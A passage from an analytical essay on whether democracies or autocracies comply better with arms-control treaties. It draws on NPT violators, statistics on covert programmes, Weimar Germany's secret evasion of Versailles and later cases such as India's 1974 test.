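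A government's internal structure may also matter. Carcelli argues in *Bureaucratic Structure and Compliance with International Agreements* that compliance suffers when several separate agencies carry out a policy, because some of them are insulated from pressure to comply. The evidence comes from a 2001 agreement among wealthy democracies to reduce "tied" aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's goods. Foreign aid differs greatly from weapons research, but a defence laboratory with its own budget and secrecy rules could be similarly insulated, and an autocracy may have such laboratories too.

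Changes of government and nationalist voters are more likely to lead to open withdrawal than to cheating. A new leader who dislikes a treaty can leave it, as several American presidents have done, and voters cannot reward a programme they don't know about. Emergency powers and official secrecy matter more for covert violations because they let a small group start a programme and hide it from the institutions that would object.

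### Asking the officials

Most of this evidence comes from states' past behavior. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, in *How political regimes affect international cooperation*, says earlier research almost unanimously found democracies more cooperative, but notes that much of it covers only the two decades after 1990. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, instead ran a survey experiment on about 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten democracies and autocracies across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas.

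The bureaucrats work in ten policy areas and consider hypothetical treaties. The researchers vary each treaty's subject, the values it represents, how it is enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply with it, then measure how these differences affect support for compliance. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially with agreements on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap when an agreement is mainly technical, when it protects states' autonomy, or when most other autocracies comply with it.

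These are only expectations. In January 2026, Schmid's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still listed the study as work in progress, with just a pre-analysis plan available, so the study does not yet support any of the competing views. Even when the results appear, they will need careful reading, because officials in an autocracy may give the answer they think is safe, and a bureaucrat who favours compliance may have no say over a secret weapons programme or may not know that it exists.

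### Where the predictions differ

The rival views often predict the same behaviour. For instance, all of them are consistent with a dictator cheating on a poorly monitored treaty. The table lists four observations on which they differ.

| Observation | Democracies are more reliable | Stakes and monitoring decide | Elites constrain leaders | Democracies have reasons to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
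| Members can barely monitor a treaty | Democracies cheat less, because insiders may leak | States with much to gain stay out or cheat | Personalist rulers cheat most | Threatened democracies cheat too |
| A party regime and a personalist dictatorship face equal stakes and monitoring | Both cheat more than a democracy would | They behave alike | The personalist dictatorship cheats more | No clear prediction |
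| A democracy changes its government | Compliance continues | Compliance continues unless the stakes or monitoring change | Compliance continues if the new leader faces the same checks | Violations or withdrawals become more likely |
| The public learns of its own government's violation | Voters punish the leader | Foreign penalties matter more than domestic ones | Colleagues punish the leader if they can | Voters may tolerate or reward the violation |

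Cases in which a democracy's violation became public are particularly useful because they show whether anyone at home punished the people responsible. If the officials kept their jobs and voters did not object, audience costs could not have done much to deter the violation. A party regime that removed its leader for breaking a treaty would support Weeks's argument, but only if his colleagues objected to the breach itself rather than to the embarrassment of being caught.

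Regime type also cannot explain why the same government behaves differently under different treaties. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, while continuing its biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The difference in monitoring is an obvious possible explanation, although Soviet leaders may also have thought the biological weapons more worth keeping.

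## Who has cheated inside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows a broad test of these predictions because its roughly 190 members include every type of regime. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires these members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses.

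The strongest single piece of evidence that democracies cheat less comes from the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. He writes in *Armed and Dangerous* (2018) that only autocracies have started or maintained illicit nuclear weapons programmes after joining the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania, Syria, Taiwan and, briefly, South Korea.

### The cases on the list

Miller and Sagan (2009), in *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?*, had already made a similar claim about governments that started a secret programme while members of the treaty. Their list covered "known or strongly suspected" cases and included Yugoslavia but not Romania. The table below covers both lists. Its programme dates come from Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's dataset and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's, as they appear in a 2012 draft of Way and Weeks's *Making it Personal*.

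| State | Joined | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1970 | From 1985 | From 1974 | Iran denies ever seeking a weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had stopped weapons work in 2003. |
| Iraq | 1969 | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 | When the programme ended, since inspectors dismantled most of it after the 1991 war |
| Libya | 1975 | 1970–2003 | Not counted | Whether its early efforts were serious enough to count |
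| North Korea | 1985 | 1980–2005 | 1982–2005 | When the programme began |
| Romania | 1970 | Explored only, 1985–1990 | 1981–1989 | Whether it went beyond research |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1970–1978 | 1972–1975 | How long work continued after it joined |
| Syria | 1969 | No entry | No entry | The Assad government denied that the building Israel bombed in 2007 was a reactor. |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1967–1977, explored again 1987–1988 | 1976 | How long the programme lasted |
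| Yugoslavia | 1970 | Explored only, 1974–1988 | 1982–1987 | Whether it went beyond research |

All nine were autocracies at the time, so none of the disputed dates would make a democracy a violator. But the dates do affect whether a state counts as having started a weapons programme after joining the treaty or continued an earlier one. By Singh and Way's dates, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan were already pursuing weapons when they joined, and only Iran and Iraq began afterwards. Sagan's later wording fits these dates better than the 2009 wording because it includes programmes that a member merely maintained.

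The difference also matters for treaty design. The best protection against a state that joins with a secret programme under way is a thorough check of what new members did before they joined. A state that complies for a decade and then changes its mind would pass that check, so the other parties have to keep monitoring it.

Australia is the democracy that comes closest to counting as a cheater. Singh and Way classify it as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1961 to 1973, and it ratified the treaty in January 1973. But by then Australia had already shelved the reactor that might have supplied plutonium, and Jo and Gartzke do not count it as having had a weapons programme.

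Even the total number of programmes is uncertain. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme and ten had acquired deliverable weapons, but summaries of the paper differ on whether 16 or 17 had launched a programme. Sagan warned in his 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, that the data might be neither accurate nor complete.

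Sagan's claim also depends on counting only weapons programmes, which breach Article II, and not lesser breaches of the inspection rules in Article III. A list of those lesser breaches would include at least one democracy, South Korea, whose scientists carried out undeclared experiments in 2000. The line between the two kinds of breach is not always clear. A policy paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2009) proposed that members agree to treat the most serious cases of deliberate non-compliance with inspections as violations of Article II too. In June 2025, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Shadow of Preemption*, the IAEA's board declared Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites and for obstructing inspectors. This finding concerned inspections and did not establish that Iran was building a weapon.

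North Korea is the only state on the list that cheated and then left. It joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors in return. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts in 1992. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal that June, and left in January 2003. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* treats the case as a partial success, because the inspectors' evidence made possible both action at the United Nations and a 1994 agreement with Washington. But North Korea still got nuclear weapons and first tested one in 2006.

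### South Korea under Park

South Korea's programme began when its government came to doubt American protection. In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw one of its two army divisions, about 20,000 troops, from the country. Park Chung-hee, a general who had taken power in a 1961 coup, set up a defence research agency and a secret weapons committee, which recommended developing nuclear weapons. In 1972 he imposed a new constitution that gave him almost unlimited power.

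Park Chung-hee's government in South Korea tried to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a research reactor from Canada that could have supplied the fuel. American officials began examining such purchases more closely after India's nuclear test in 1974, and soon concluded that Park wanted a bomb. Under pressure from Canada and the United States, South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975. Two months later Park told American journalists that his country would develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. The United States then threatened to end its help with civilian nuclear power and to reconsider the wider relationship, and Park gave up the French plant in January 1976.

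Sources differ on how long South Korea's violation lasted. A declassified 1978 CIA study concluded that Park authorised a weapons programme in late 1974 and suspended it in December 1976, about 20 months after ratification. Singh and Way date the programme's end to 1978, and Jo and Gartzke date it to 1975, the year South Korea joined. It is also debatable what Park violated. Article II forbids a member to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not define the word, and South Korea never had the plutonium to make one.

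American pressure ended South Korea's programme, and nobody inside the country did. The press was censored, the legislature was weak, and the country did not become a democracy until more than a decade after Park suspended the work. Bell (2023) lists South Korea with West Germany, Sweden and Taiwan as states that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programmes. Two of the four were democracies and two were dictatorships, so a patron's leverage may matter more than regime type. In the decision rule, the United States could make C very large for a state that relied on its protection.

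Fear of attack may not fully explain Park's decision, however. *Broken Nuclear Vows* (Whang 2016), a Stanford honours thesis, combined a statistical analysis of the treaty's members with a case study of South Korea. It argued that leaders also violate or comply with the treaty for reasons other than security.

### Programmes outside the treaty

India and Israel, both democracies, pursued nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but so did some non-democracies. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, the states with active weapons programmes that declined to join also included Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa. The military ruled Argentina, Brazil and, for much of the period, Pakistan, while South Africa denied most of its people the vote.

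In *Disaggregating Noncompliance*, Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012) studied all the countries with active nuclear weapons programmes between 1968 and 2004. They separated those that cheated inside the treaty, which they call predation, from those that abstained by staying outside it. They expected democracies to abstain more often because democratic leaders face tighter constraints at home.

The results partly supported them. With controls for other influences, including the factors that lead states to want nuclear weapons, greater constraints on the executive made cheating inside the treaty less likely. Electoral mandates made no apparent difference.

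This combination fits a covert programme, which legislators can sometimes obstruct even when voters don't know about it. A democracy with few checks on its leader may therefore be no safer a treaty partner than an autocracy with equally few. But the study covers only states that were already seeking weapons, so it cannot show whether constraints make a state less likely to want them.

The result must rest on few countries, because by Singh and Way's dates only 14 states pursued weapons at some point between 1968 and 2004. Six did so as members of the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan. Three of the 14, Australia, India and Israel, were democracies throughout their programmes. None of these three pursued weapons as a member, if Australia's programme ended when it ratified the treaty.

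A simple calculation shows how far this pattern could be luck. If chance alone had picked six of the 14 states to cheat inside the treaty, it would have missed all three democracies with probability

(8/14) × (7/13) × (6/12) ≈ 15%.

Singh and Way also record programmes in Argentina and Brazil until 1990, several years after civilians replaced the generals. Counting each country's civilian period as a separate case gives five democracies among 16 cases, and the probability drops to about 6%. The pattern favours the arguments of Sagan and of Fuhrmann and Berejikian, but its strength depends heavily on two ambiguous cases. A statistical model can treat each year of each programme as an observation, which gives about 190 observations on these dates. These are not independent decisions, because a government that cheats one year will usually continue the next.

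Dependence on a patron may also explain who joined. India and Israel began pursuing weapons before the treaty existed, and neither depended on a patron that was able and willing to make it join. North Korea needed Soviet reactors, while South Korea and Taiwan needed American protection, so all three had reasons to sign a treaty they did not intend to keep. Fuhrmann and Berejikian's controls may capture some of this, but dependence would be hard to separate from regime type with so few countries.

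South Africa shows that even a very secretive government can join the treaty honestly. It built nuclear weapons while outside the treaty, dismantled them, and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991. Scheinman (2021) adds that Argentina and Brazil abandoned their presumed weapons programmes after both had moved from military to civilian rule. He cautions, however, that the small number of cases makes any judgment about proliferation difficult.

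### Seeking weapons and breaking the treaty

A larger body of research covers which regimes seek nuclear weapons. Several statistical studies, including those by Singh and Way and by Jo and Gartzke, found that a state's level of democracy made little or no difference. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Way and Weeks (2014) argued in *Making It Personal* that these studies missed an important effect by treating all autocracies alike. A personalist dictator has unusually strong reasons to want a bomb. He fears that foreign powers will overthrow him, but an army competent enough to resist them might overthrow him too. A nuclear programme offers protection while keeping the new military power in the hands of scientists, who are less likely to stage a coup. He also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or the foreign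 sanctions.

The estimates in the 2012 draft of the study cover 1946 to 2009. Way and Weeks measured personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. According to Singh and Way's dates for when states pursued nuclear weapons, personalist regimes did so in 7% of their years in power, compared with 2.1% for all other regimes. Jo and Gartzke's dates give 5.4% and about 2.7%.

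The gap remained after Way and Weeks controlled for military and industrial capabilities, income per head, and the number of bordering states, a rough measure of external threat. When they also excluded the smallest economies, the odds that a personalist regime was pursuing weapons were 4.95 times those of other regimes using one set of dates and 6.11 times using the other. They deliberately left alliances and past conflicts out of their main models. If personalist rulers start more conflicts, and conflicts make a bomb more attractive, controlling for conflict would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure. The result held when they added measures of conflict and rivalry as a check.

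Part of the gap could reflect slow programmes. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Libya tried for more than three decades and failed badly, which adds many years of pursuit to the personalist total. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a state would start a programme in a given year, and found it was 2.4 to 3.2 times as high for personalist regimes as for others. This estimate is less certain because it depends on only 15 to 17 programme starts, and only four of its eight versions are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

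Other autocracies were not significantly more likely than democracies to pursue nuclear weapons, which fits Weeks's earlier argument about autocrats who answer to colleagues.

However, a state can seek nuclear weapons without breaking a treaty. Of the 17 programmes started since 1946 in Singh and Way's data, eight began before the NPT entered into force, including those of Britain, France and China. Only two, Iran's and Iraq's, began after the state had joined. Way and Weeks's finding is therefore mainly about G, how much a regime wants the weapon, and only indirectly about whether it will cheat to get it.

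Way and Weeks name Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as personalist regimes, and these are half of Sagan's eight violators. The other half shows that regimes can cheat without being personalist. Way and Weeks do not code Iran as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although they acknowledge that many scholars would. Geddes and her colleagues class Taiwan as a party regime during its nuclear programme.

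### How much zero violations can prove

Even if no democracy has run a secret weapons programme inside the NPT, the underlying risk may not be zero. Suppose that each of n comparable democracies has the same probability p of cheating and that they decide independently. The probability that none of them cheats is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

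p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This upper bound on the risk of cheating is about 7% with 40 democracies and 26% with ten. With only five democracies, clean records would be compatible with a risk as high as 45%.

The result then depends on which democracies are comparable. Dozens belong to the treaty, but Luxembourg's compliance is little evidence of how a democracy would behave if it badly wanted a bomb. One rough sign of a motive is that a state had considered nuclear weapons before. In the appendix to Way and Weeks's draft, only Australia, Sweden and Switzerland explored or pursued weapons as democracies and then joined the treaty as non-nuclear members without a change of regime. With three cases, the upper bound on the rate of cheating is 63%.

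A broader count could include West Germany, Italy and Japan, which faced the Soviet Union and had the necessary industry, as well as the democracies that replaced dictatorships in Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. That would bring the total to ten, but some of them had a much weaker motive. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had largely settled their rivalry before they joined the treaty in the 1990s.

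A clean record among democracies is stronger evidence that they cheat less if autocracies with similar motives cheated often. If half of those autocracies cheated, and democracies were equally likely to cheat, the chance that ten democracies would all comply is about 0.1%. If one in five cheated, the chance is about 11%. Nobody knows the rate for autocracies, because an autocracy that badly wanted nuclear weapons but joined the treaty and complied might have left no programme for historians to find.

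American protection also makes the comparison harder. West Germany, Italy and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. The American think tank CNAS (2026) counts such security commitments among the main barriers to proliferation, because they reduce allies' perceived need for the bomb. An ally also risks losing its protection if the United States catches it cheating. The democracies with the strongest enemies therefore often had a lower G and a higher C than an isolated dictator such as Saddam Hussein.

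American protection cannot be the whole explanation, since South Korea and Taiwan also had it when they cheated. West Germany and Japan also doubted American promises, but no one has shown that either ran a weapons programme after joining the treaty. The contrast is some evidence that regime type mattered, although it rests on four countries with different histories. Democracy cannot explain why South Korea stopped, because Park was still in power.

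The assumption that states decide independently is also doubtful. If forty democracies comply because the same ally protects them, their compliance provides much less information than forty separate decisions would. Members may also respond to one another. Kaplow (2022), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*, argues that states are willing to comply only as long as others do, so a long period with few violations encourages compliance and a series of violations encourages cheating. This resembles Dothan's idea of contagion but does not depend on regime type. It implies that democracies may comply partly because they have confidence in the treaty as a whole.

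Every weapons programme that researchers have so far established inside the NPT belonged to an autocracy, and leaders with fewer constraints were more likely to join the treaty and cheat. But most autocratic members have no known weapons programme, and few democratic members ever had both a strong motive to seek nuclear weapons and no powerful protector. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that constrained governments avoid making promises they intend to break, but much weaker evidence about what a democracy would do if it came to want nuclear weapons badly after joining.

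South Korea could eventually provide that evidence. It is now a democracy, it faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and most South Koreans regularly say in polls that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A South Korean government that decided to build a bomb would have to either announce its withdrawal and face sanctions before it had a weapon, or start in secret, as Park did.

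## Covert breaches by democracies

No democracy is known to have run a secret weapons programme while party to the NPT, so the best evidence of how a democracy hides a violation comes from an older treaty. Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) had free elections, rival parties and thousands of newspapers, but its army and navy broke the Treaty of Versailles almost from the day it took effect. Journalists and a former head of government exposed some of these violations while they were still under way, which makes it possible to see how the press, parliament and courts responded.

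### How Germany evaded the Versailles limits

The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and its navy to 15,000 sailors. It banned military aircraft, submarines, tanks and chemical weapons, and abolished the general staff. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time, but the Allies let the German army appoint the officers who arranged the visits. According to Koch and colleagues, these officers often delayed inspectors or kept them out, frequently citing safety.

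The army kept its general staff but called it the Troop Office. It trained short-term volunteers and kept ties to paramilitary groups full of former soldiers, so it could call on far more men than the treaty allowed.

The army of Weimar Germany sent some of its most sensitive work to the Soviet Union. In 1921 it set up a special section for this work with the knowledge of the chancellor, Joseph Wirth. The aircraft company Junkers opened a factory near Moscow, and Soviet plants made shells for the German army. The two armies later ran a tank school at Kazan and a flying school at Lipetsk, which trained almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers. Allied inspectors had no right to visit these sites, and German reporters could not easily reach them. A democracy could therefore use a dictatorship's secrecy to hide work that its own openness might have exposed.

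German firms also provided cover. The arms maker Krupp called its tank prototypes "tractors" and developed weapons through its companies in Sweden and the Netherlands. Koch and colleagues point out that the work abroad may not have broken the treaty, which banned importing and exporting arms but did not explicitly bar German-owned firms from making them in other countries. Three German shipyards ran a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, and the navy kept in touch with it through a dummy company. One of the bureau's submarines was built in Cadiz, Spain.

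Much of the navy's money came from a secret fund under Captain Walter Lohmann, the subject of the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*. The fund began with at least $25 million from the sale of scrapped warships. It later received about $2.5 million that the Reichstag, the German parliament, had voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. A single inspector, chosen by Lohmann, audited the accounts but had no authority to question what the money was for. The Reichstag's power to refuse funds was of little use because no one had asked it to approve most of the money.

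### Who knew

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army until 1926, reportedly tried to hide its violations from the government, but some ministers knew of them. Otto Gessler, the defence minister from 1920 to 1928, trusted Lohmann with the secret fund. Gustav Stresemann, who was chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister until his death in 1929, knew of many of the violations and approved of them. It is less clear how much other ministers knew in the early years.

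Some leading Social Democrats took part too. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, describes a secret agreement of January 1923 between Gessler and Carl Severing, Prussia's Social Democratic interior minister, that coordinated the army's border units with the Prussian authorities. Bergien (2008), in *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service*, found wide support for the illegal mobilisation plans nationally and locally, and civil servants helped to prepare them.

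Paul Levi, a Social Democratic deputy and lawyer, said in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed illegal rearmament. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was then defending journalists accused of treason, and it helped his clients if the whole political class shared the blame. But so many civilians were involved that it is hard to treat the programme as the work of a few disobedient generals.

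### The Manchester Guardian and Scheidemann, 1926

On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian's Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, reported that Junkers had agreed with the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024) reproduces an account of his article from Frank McDonough's history of the Weimar Republic. Some of the information then circulating came from Junkers, which had lost money in Russia, blamed the army and sent deputies a memorandum about it.

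Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had led Germany's government in 1919, raised the matter in the Reichstag on 16 December. He disclosed the German army's evasion of the 100,000-man limit and its cooperation with the Soviet army, according to the chronology *December 1926*. Deputies shouted "traitor" and the Nationalists walked out, as described in the newspaper report *CRISIS IN REICHSTAG*. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx declined to answer the speech, saying its details concerned past events, while Wirth defended the irregularities as a way to secure the Polish frontier. The Communist speaker denied that the German army had dealt with Russia at all, according to the Hawera Star's *SECRET ARMING* (1926).

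The Reichstag passed a vote of no confidence the next day and the government resigned. The motion passed with the votes of the Nationalists, who had no objection to rearmament and wanted seats in the next cabinet. They got those seats in January 1927, and Gessler stayed on as defence minister, so the vote was not clearly the punishment that audience cost theory predicts.

The foreign reaction was even weaker. Koch and colleagues write that the Allies had long known about everything in the speech except the cooperation with Russia. The Allied military commission left Germany in January 1927 (*Timeline of the Weimar Republic*), although several disputes over compliance remained open. The German and Soviet armies continued to work together until 1933.

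### The Lohmann affair, 1927

The next exposure began with Phoebus, a failing film company that Lohmann had funded. He had hoped to pay for secret projects with business profits, and his other ventures included a bacon exporter and a scheme to make motor fuel from potatoes. He put more than $2.5 million into Phoebus, which had capital of about $1 million, partly to produce patriotic films and partly to use its foreign offices for spying. He hid most of this support from his superiors.

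Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the Berliner Tageblatt, suspected that Phoebus had official backing. A former director who had resigned in disgust confirmed it, apparently out of spite. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. But he thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right, and did not realise that Lohmann's main job was to evade the treaty.

The cabinet worked to keep it that way. It suspended Lohmann, pressed the newspaper to silence Wenkel, and had Marx ask party leaders not to discuss the matter. Before the Reichstag had to approve money for Phoebus's debts, the government announced that Gessler and the navy's commander would resign. Gessler submitted his resignation before he had to face the debate, in a letter that the Bundesarchiv's *Kabinettsbildung* dates to 4 January 1928. Time's *Foreign News* reported that he publicly blamed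 ill health and a personal blow. One Communist deputy correctly told the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain, but he also alleged a capitalist plot against the Soviet Union, and most newspapers ignored him.

Lohmann kept a reduced pension. The government did not court-martial him, partly because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations.

The affair improved oversight. The cabinet created a commission to approve all the armed forces' secret projects. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office, so the state's chief auditor was now in on the secret. But the commission was meant to prevent waste and embarrassment, not to enforce the treaty. According to the CIA study, spending on illegal projects then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, although Hitler took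 power in January of that year.

A change of government did not end the programme either. In May 1928 the Social Democrats, who had campaigned against the cost of a new armoured ship, won their largest share of the vote since 1919. Their leader, Hermann Müller, who had signed the Versailles Treaty for Germany in 1919, became chancellor. His cabinet approved the ship and, as Tscheu describes, continued the state's takeover of the army's illegal rearmament. Rotation in office had given a critical party access to the secret, as theorists of democratic commitment might hope, but the party did not disclose it.

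### The conviction of Carl von Ossietzky, 1931

German courts punished people who disclosed treaty violations. A journalist could be prosecuted under an old treason clause or the Espionage Act of 1914, even if the activity he exposed was illegal. In 1923 the supreme court, the Reichsgericht, convicted Walter Oehme for reporting on secret recruitment and plans for a border force. It held that the Versailles Treaty bound states, not their citizens. It also declared his reports untrue, apparently on the advice of the foreign and defence ministries, although Gessler and Severing had secretly agreed to cooperate on border defence that January. A ruling of April 1929, summarised in *Spionagegesetz* (1931), repeated that the treaty gave individual Germans no right to reveal breaches of it to a foreign government.

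The best-known case began on 12 March 1929, when the weekly Die Weltbühne published an article by Walter Kreiser about secret military aviation. Kreiser wrote that Lufthansa's coastal flying department was a disguised branch of the navy. The department had previously been Severa, an organisation financed by Lohmann, and had survived the scandal of 1927 under its new name. A similar army unit at a Berlin airfield had moved and changed its name to avoid questions in the Reichstag. Each unit had about 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were not always in Germany.

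In November 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison. The judgment confirmed much of what they had published. According to a later decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1992), the judges relied on a military expert who testified that both units were disguised military establishments. The defence pointed out that some of the facts had already appeared in the minutes of the Reichstag's budget committee in February 1928. The judges accepted this but convicted the two men over the new details, such as the army unit's change of name and the number of aircraft. Deputies could therefore have read part of the story a year before the public, and the flying had continued.

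Kreiser fled to France and published more. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in 1938 from the effects of his detention. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) refused his daughter's request to reopen the case, because German law allowed the court to consider new facts but not to correct errors in the original court's legal reasoning.

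Tscheu found that the Reichsgericht usually followed the Foreign Office's view of what would harm Germany abroad, whereas historians have often attributed such trials to judges who hated the republic. The Foreign Office often had prosecutors drop cases because a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. The Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only 11 cases during the period, most of them involving Communists, and parliament repeatedly granted amnesties. She therefore doubts that the prosecutions deterred many writers. Her view that pacifist journalists were often inaccurate is less secure, because it draws on records from ministries that wanted to discredit them. If she is right about the judges, the courts were mostly following elected governments. That would be stronger evidence against the claim that independent courts make a democracy comply than judges' hostility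 to the republic would be.

### Why exposure changed so little

The decision rule suggests an explanation. By the late 1920s the Allies knew about many of the violations but did little about them, so d was high but C was low.

Germany had risked heavier foreign penalties for violations at first. In 1920 and 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. In 1925 they postponed their withdrawal from the area around Cologne, partly because of German violations. The Locarno treaties of that year eased Franco-German relations, and Britain and France then lost interest in enforcement. Once the inspectors had left, Krupp moved its secret design bureau back to its main works in Essen, and prohibited production began to increase. The German press was not noticeably less free in 1928 than in 1926, which suggests that inspectors and foreign penalties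 mattered. However, German cabinets were also becoming more willing to support the programme, which may also explain part of the increase.

Weimar may be a poor guide to other democracies. The republic was young and had inherited an army that did not respect it. The Allies also forced the treaty on it, presenting the terms in May 1919 and rejecting most of the changes Germany asked for. Many Germans saw no moral duty to comply, and Elz writes in *Foreign policy* that until 1933 German policy constantly aimed to revise the treaty. Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept.

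The objection that the treaty was imposed is strong. The imposition helps explain why so few people wanted to punish the violators, and it makes Weimar weak evidence of how a democracy treats limits it has freely chosen. Germany did accept one limit voluntarily. At Locarno it reaffirmed that the Rhineland, its border region with France, would stay demilitarised, and Hitler broke that commitment by sending in the army in 1936. But troops marching into the Rhineland would have been impossible to hide, and Allied forces occupied part of it until 1930, so consent may not explain why Weimar respected this limit while breaking others.

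The republic's weakness explains the violations less well, because the cabinet took charge of the secret programme from 1927 and spending on it grew. If the violations had occurred only because elected ministers could not control the army, they should have shrunk as ministers gained control.

Democracy may still have limited the scale of the Weimar violations. Koch and colleagues judge that none of them had a dramatic military effect by itself, whereas Hitler's government ordered 750 tanks from Krupp for delivery by March 1935. They also think that critics in a democracy might have revealed how weak the German army still was when Hitler was bluffing. But the Weimar governments had less money and, until 1927, inspectors in the country, which could also explain the smaller scale. Their preparations also made Hitler's faster rearmament possible.

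### India's nuclear test, 1974

Violations by more established democracies are often harder to classify, and some disputes, such as the one over American research under the Biological Weapons Convention, are about what a treaty permits.

India exploded a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use what they provided only for peaceful purposes.

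India prepared the test in secret, and it is best described as a disputed breach of two supply agreements, one with Canada and one with the United States. It did not violate the NPT, which India had not joined, or the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground explosions. The dispute is over whether "peaceful" use included nuclear explosions. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and both superpowers had studied nuclear explosives for purposes such as excavation. But Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, and Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists in charge, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

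Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, a few advisers and about 75 scientists and engineers knew of the preparations for the test. She did not put the decision to the full cabinet, and parliament and the press learned of the test only when the government announced it. It is not surprising that the secret held, because if each of 75 insiders had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak over two years would be only about 14%.

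The test was popular in India but drew penalties from abroad. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days and ended it in 1976, and the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear exports. India did not test again until 1998.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments, 2000

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its state atomic energy institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. Some of it was enriched to 77%, not far below the level usually preferred for weapons, but a bomb would need many kilograms. The country also admitted that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982, when it was still a dictatorship. The government said it had neither authorised nor known about the laser experiments.

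South Korea had clearly failed to report nuclear material and activities that its safeguards agreement under Article III of the NPT required it to report. The IAEA's director general called this a matter of serious concern, but the agency's board did not formally find the country in non-compliance or refer it to the UN Security Council. Nobody established that the experiments were part of a weapons programme in breach of Article II. Whang includes the experiments among South Korea's violations of the treaty. But if the government did not authorise them, as it says, they were not a covert violation. Its account is hard to check from outside because the scientists worked for a state laboratory.

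Verification led to the discovery of the laser work. In February 2004 an additional agreement with the IAEA took effect, requiring South Korea to make fuller declarations and giving inspectors wider access. The government said it learned of the work while preparing those declarations. South Korea had been a democracy throughout the previous four years, but neither its press nor its legislature had found the work.

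### The Diego Garcia cable, 2009

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Britain signed it in December 2008 and ratified it in May 2010. The United States never joined, and it kept cluster munitions at its base on Diego Garcia, a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean. Britain asked the United States to remove them by 2013.

In a May 2009 cable, the American embassy in London reported a conversation about letting the United States temporarily bring such weapons onto British territory for particular missions. A Foreign Office official suggested that the two governments complete the arrangement only after Parliament had dealt with ratification, so that ministers could avoid a debate about an exception for Diego Garcia. WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2010. The Foreign Office denied misleading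 Parliament.

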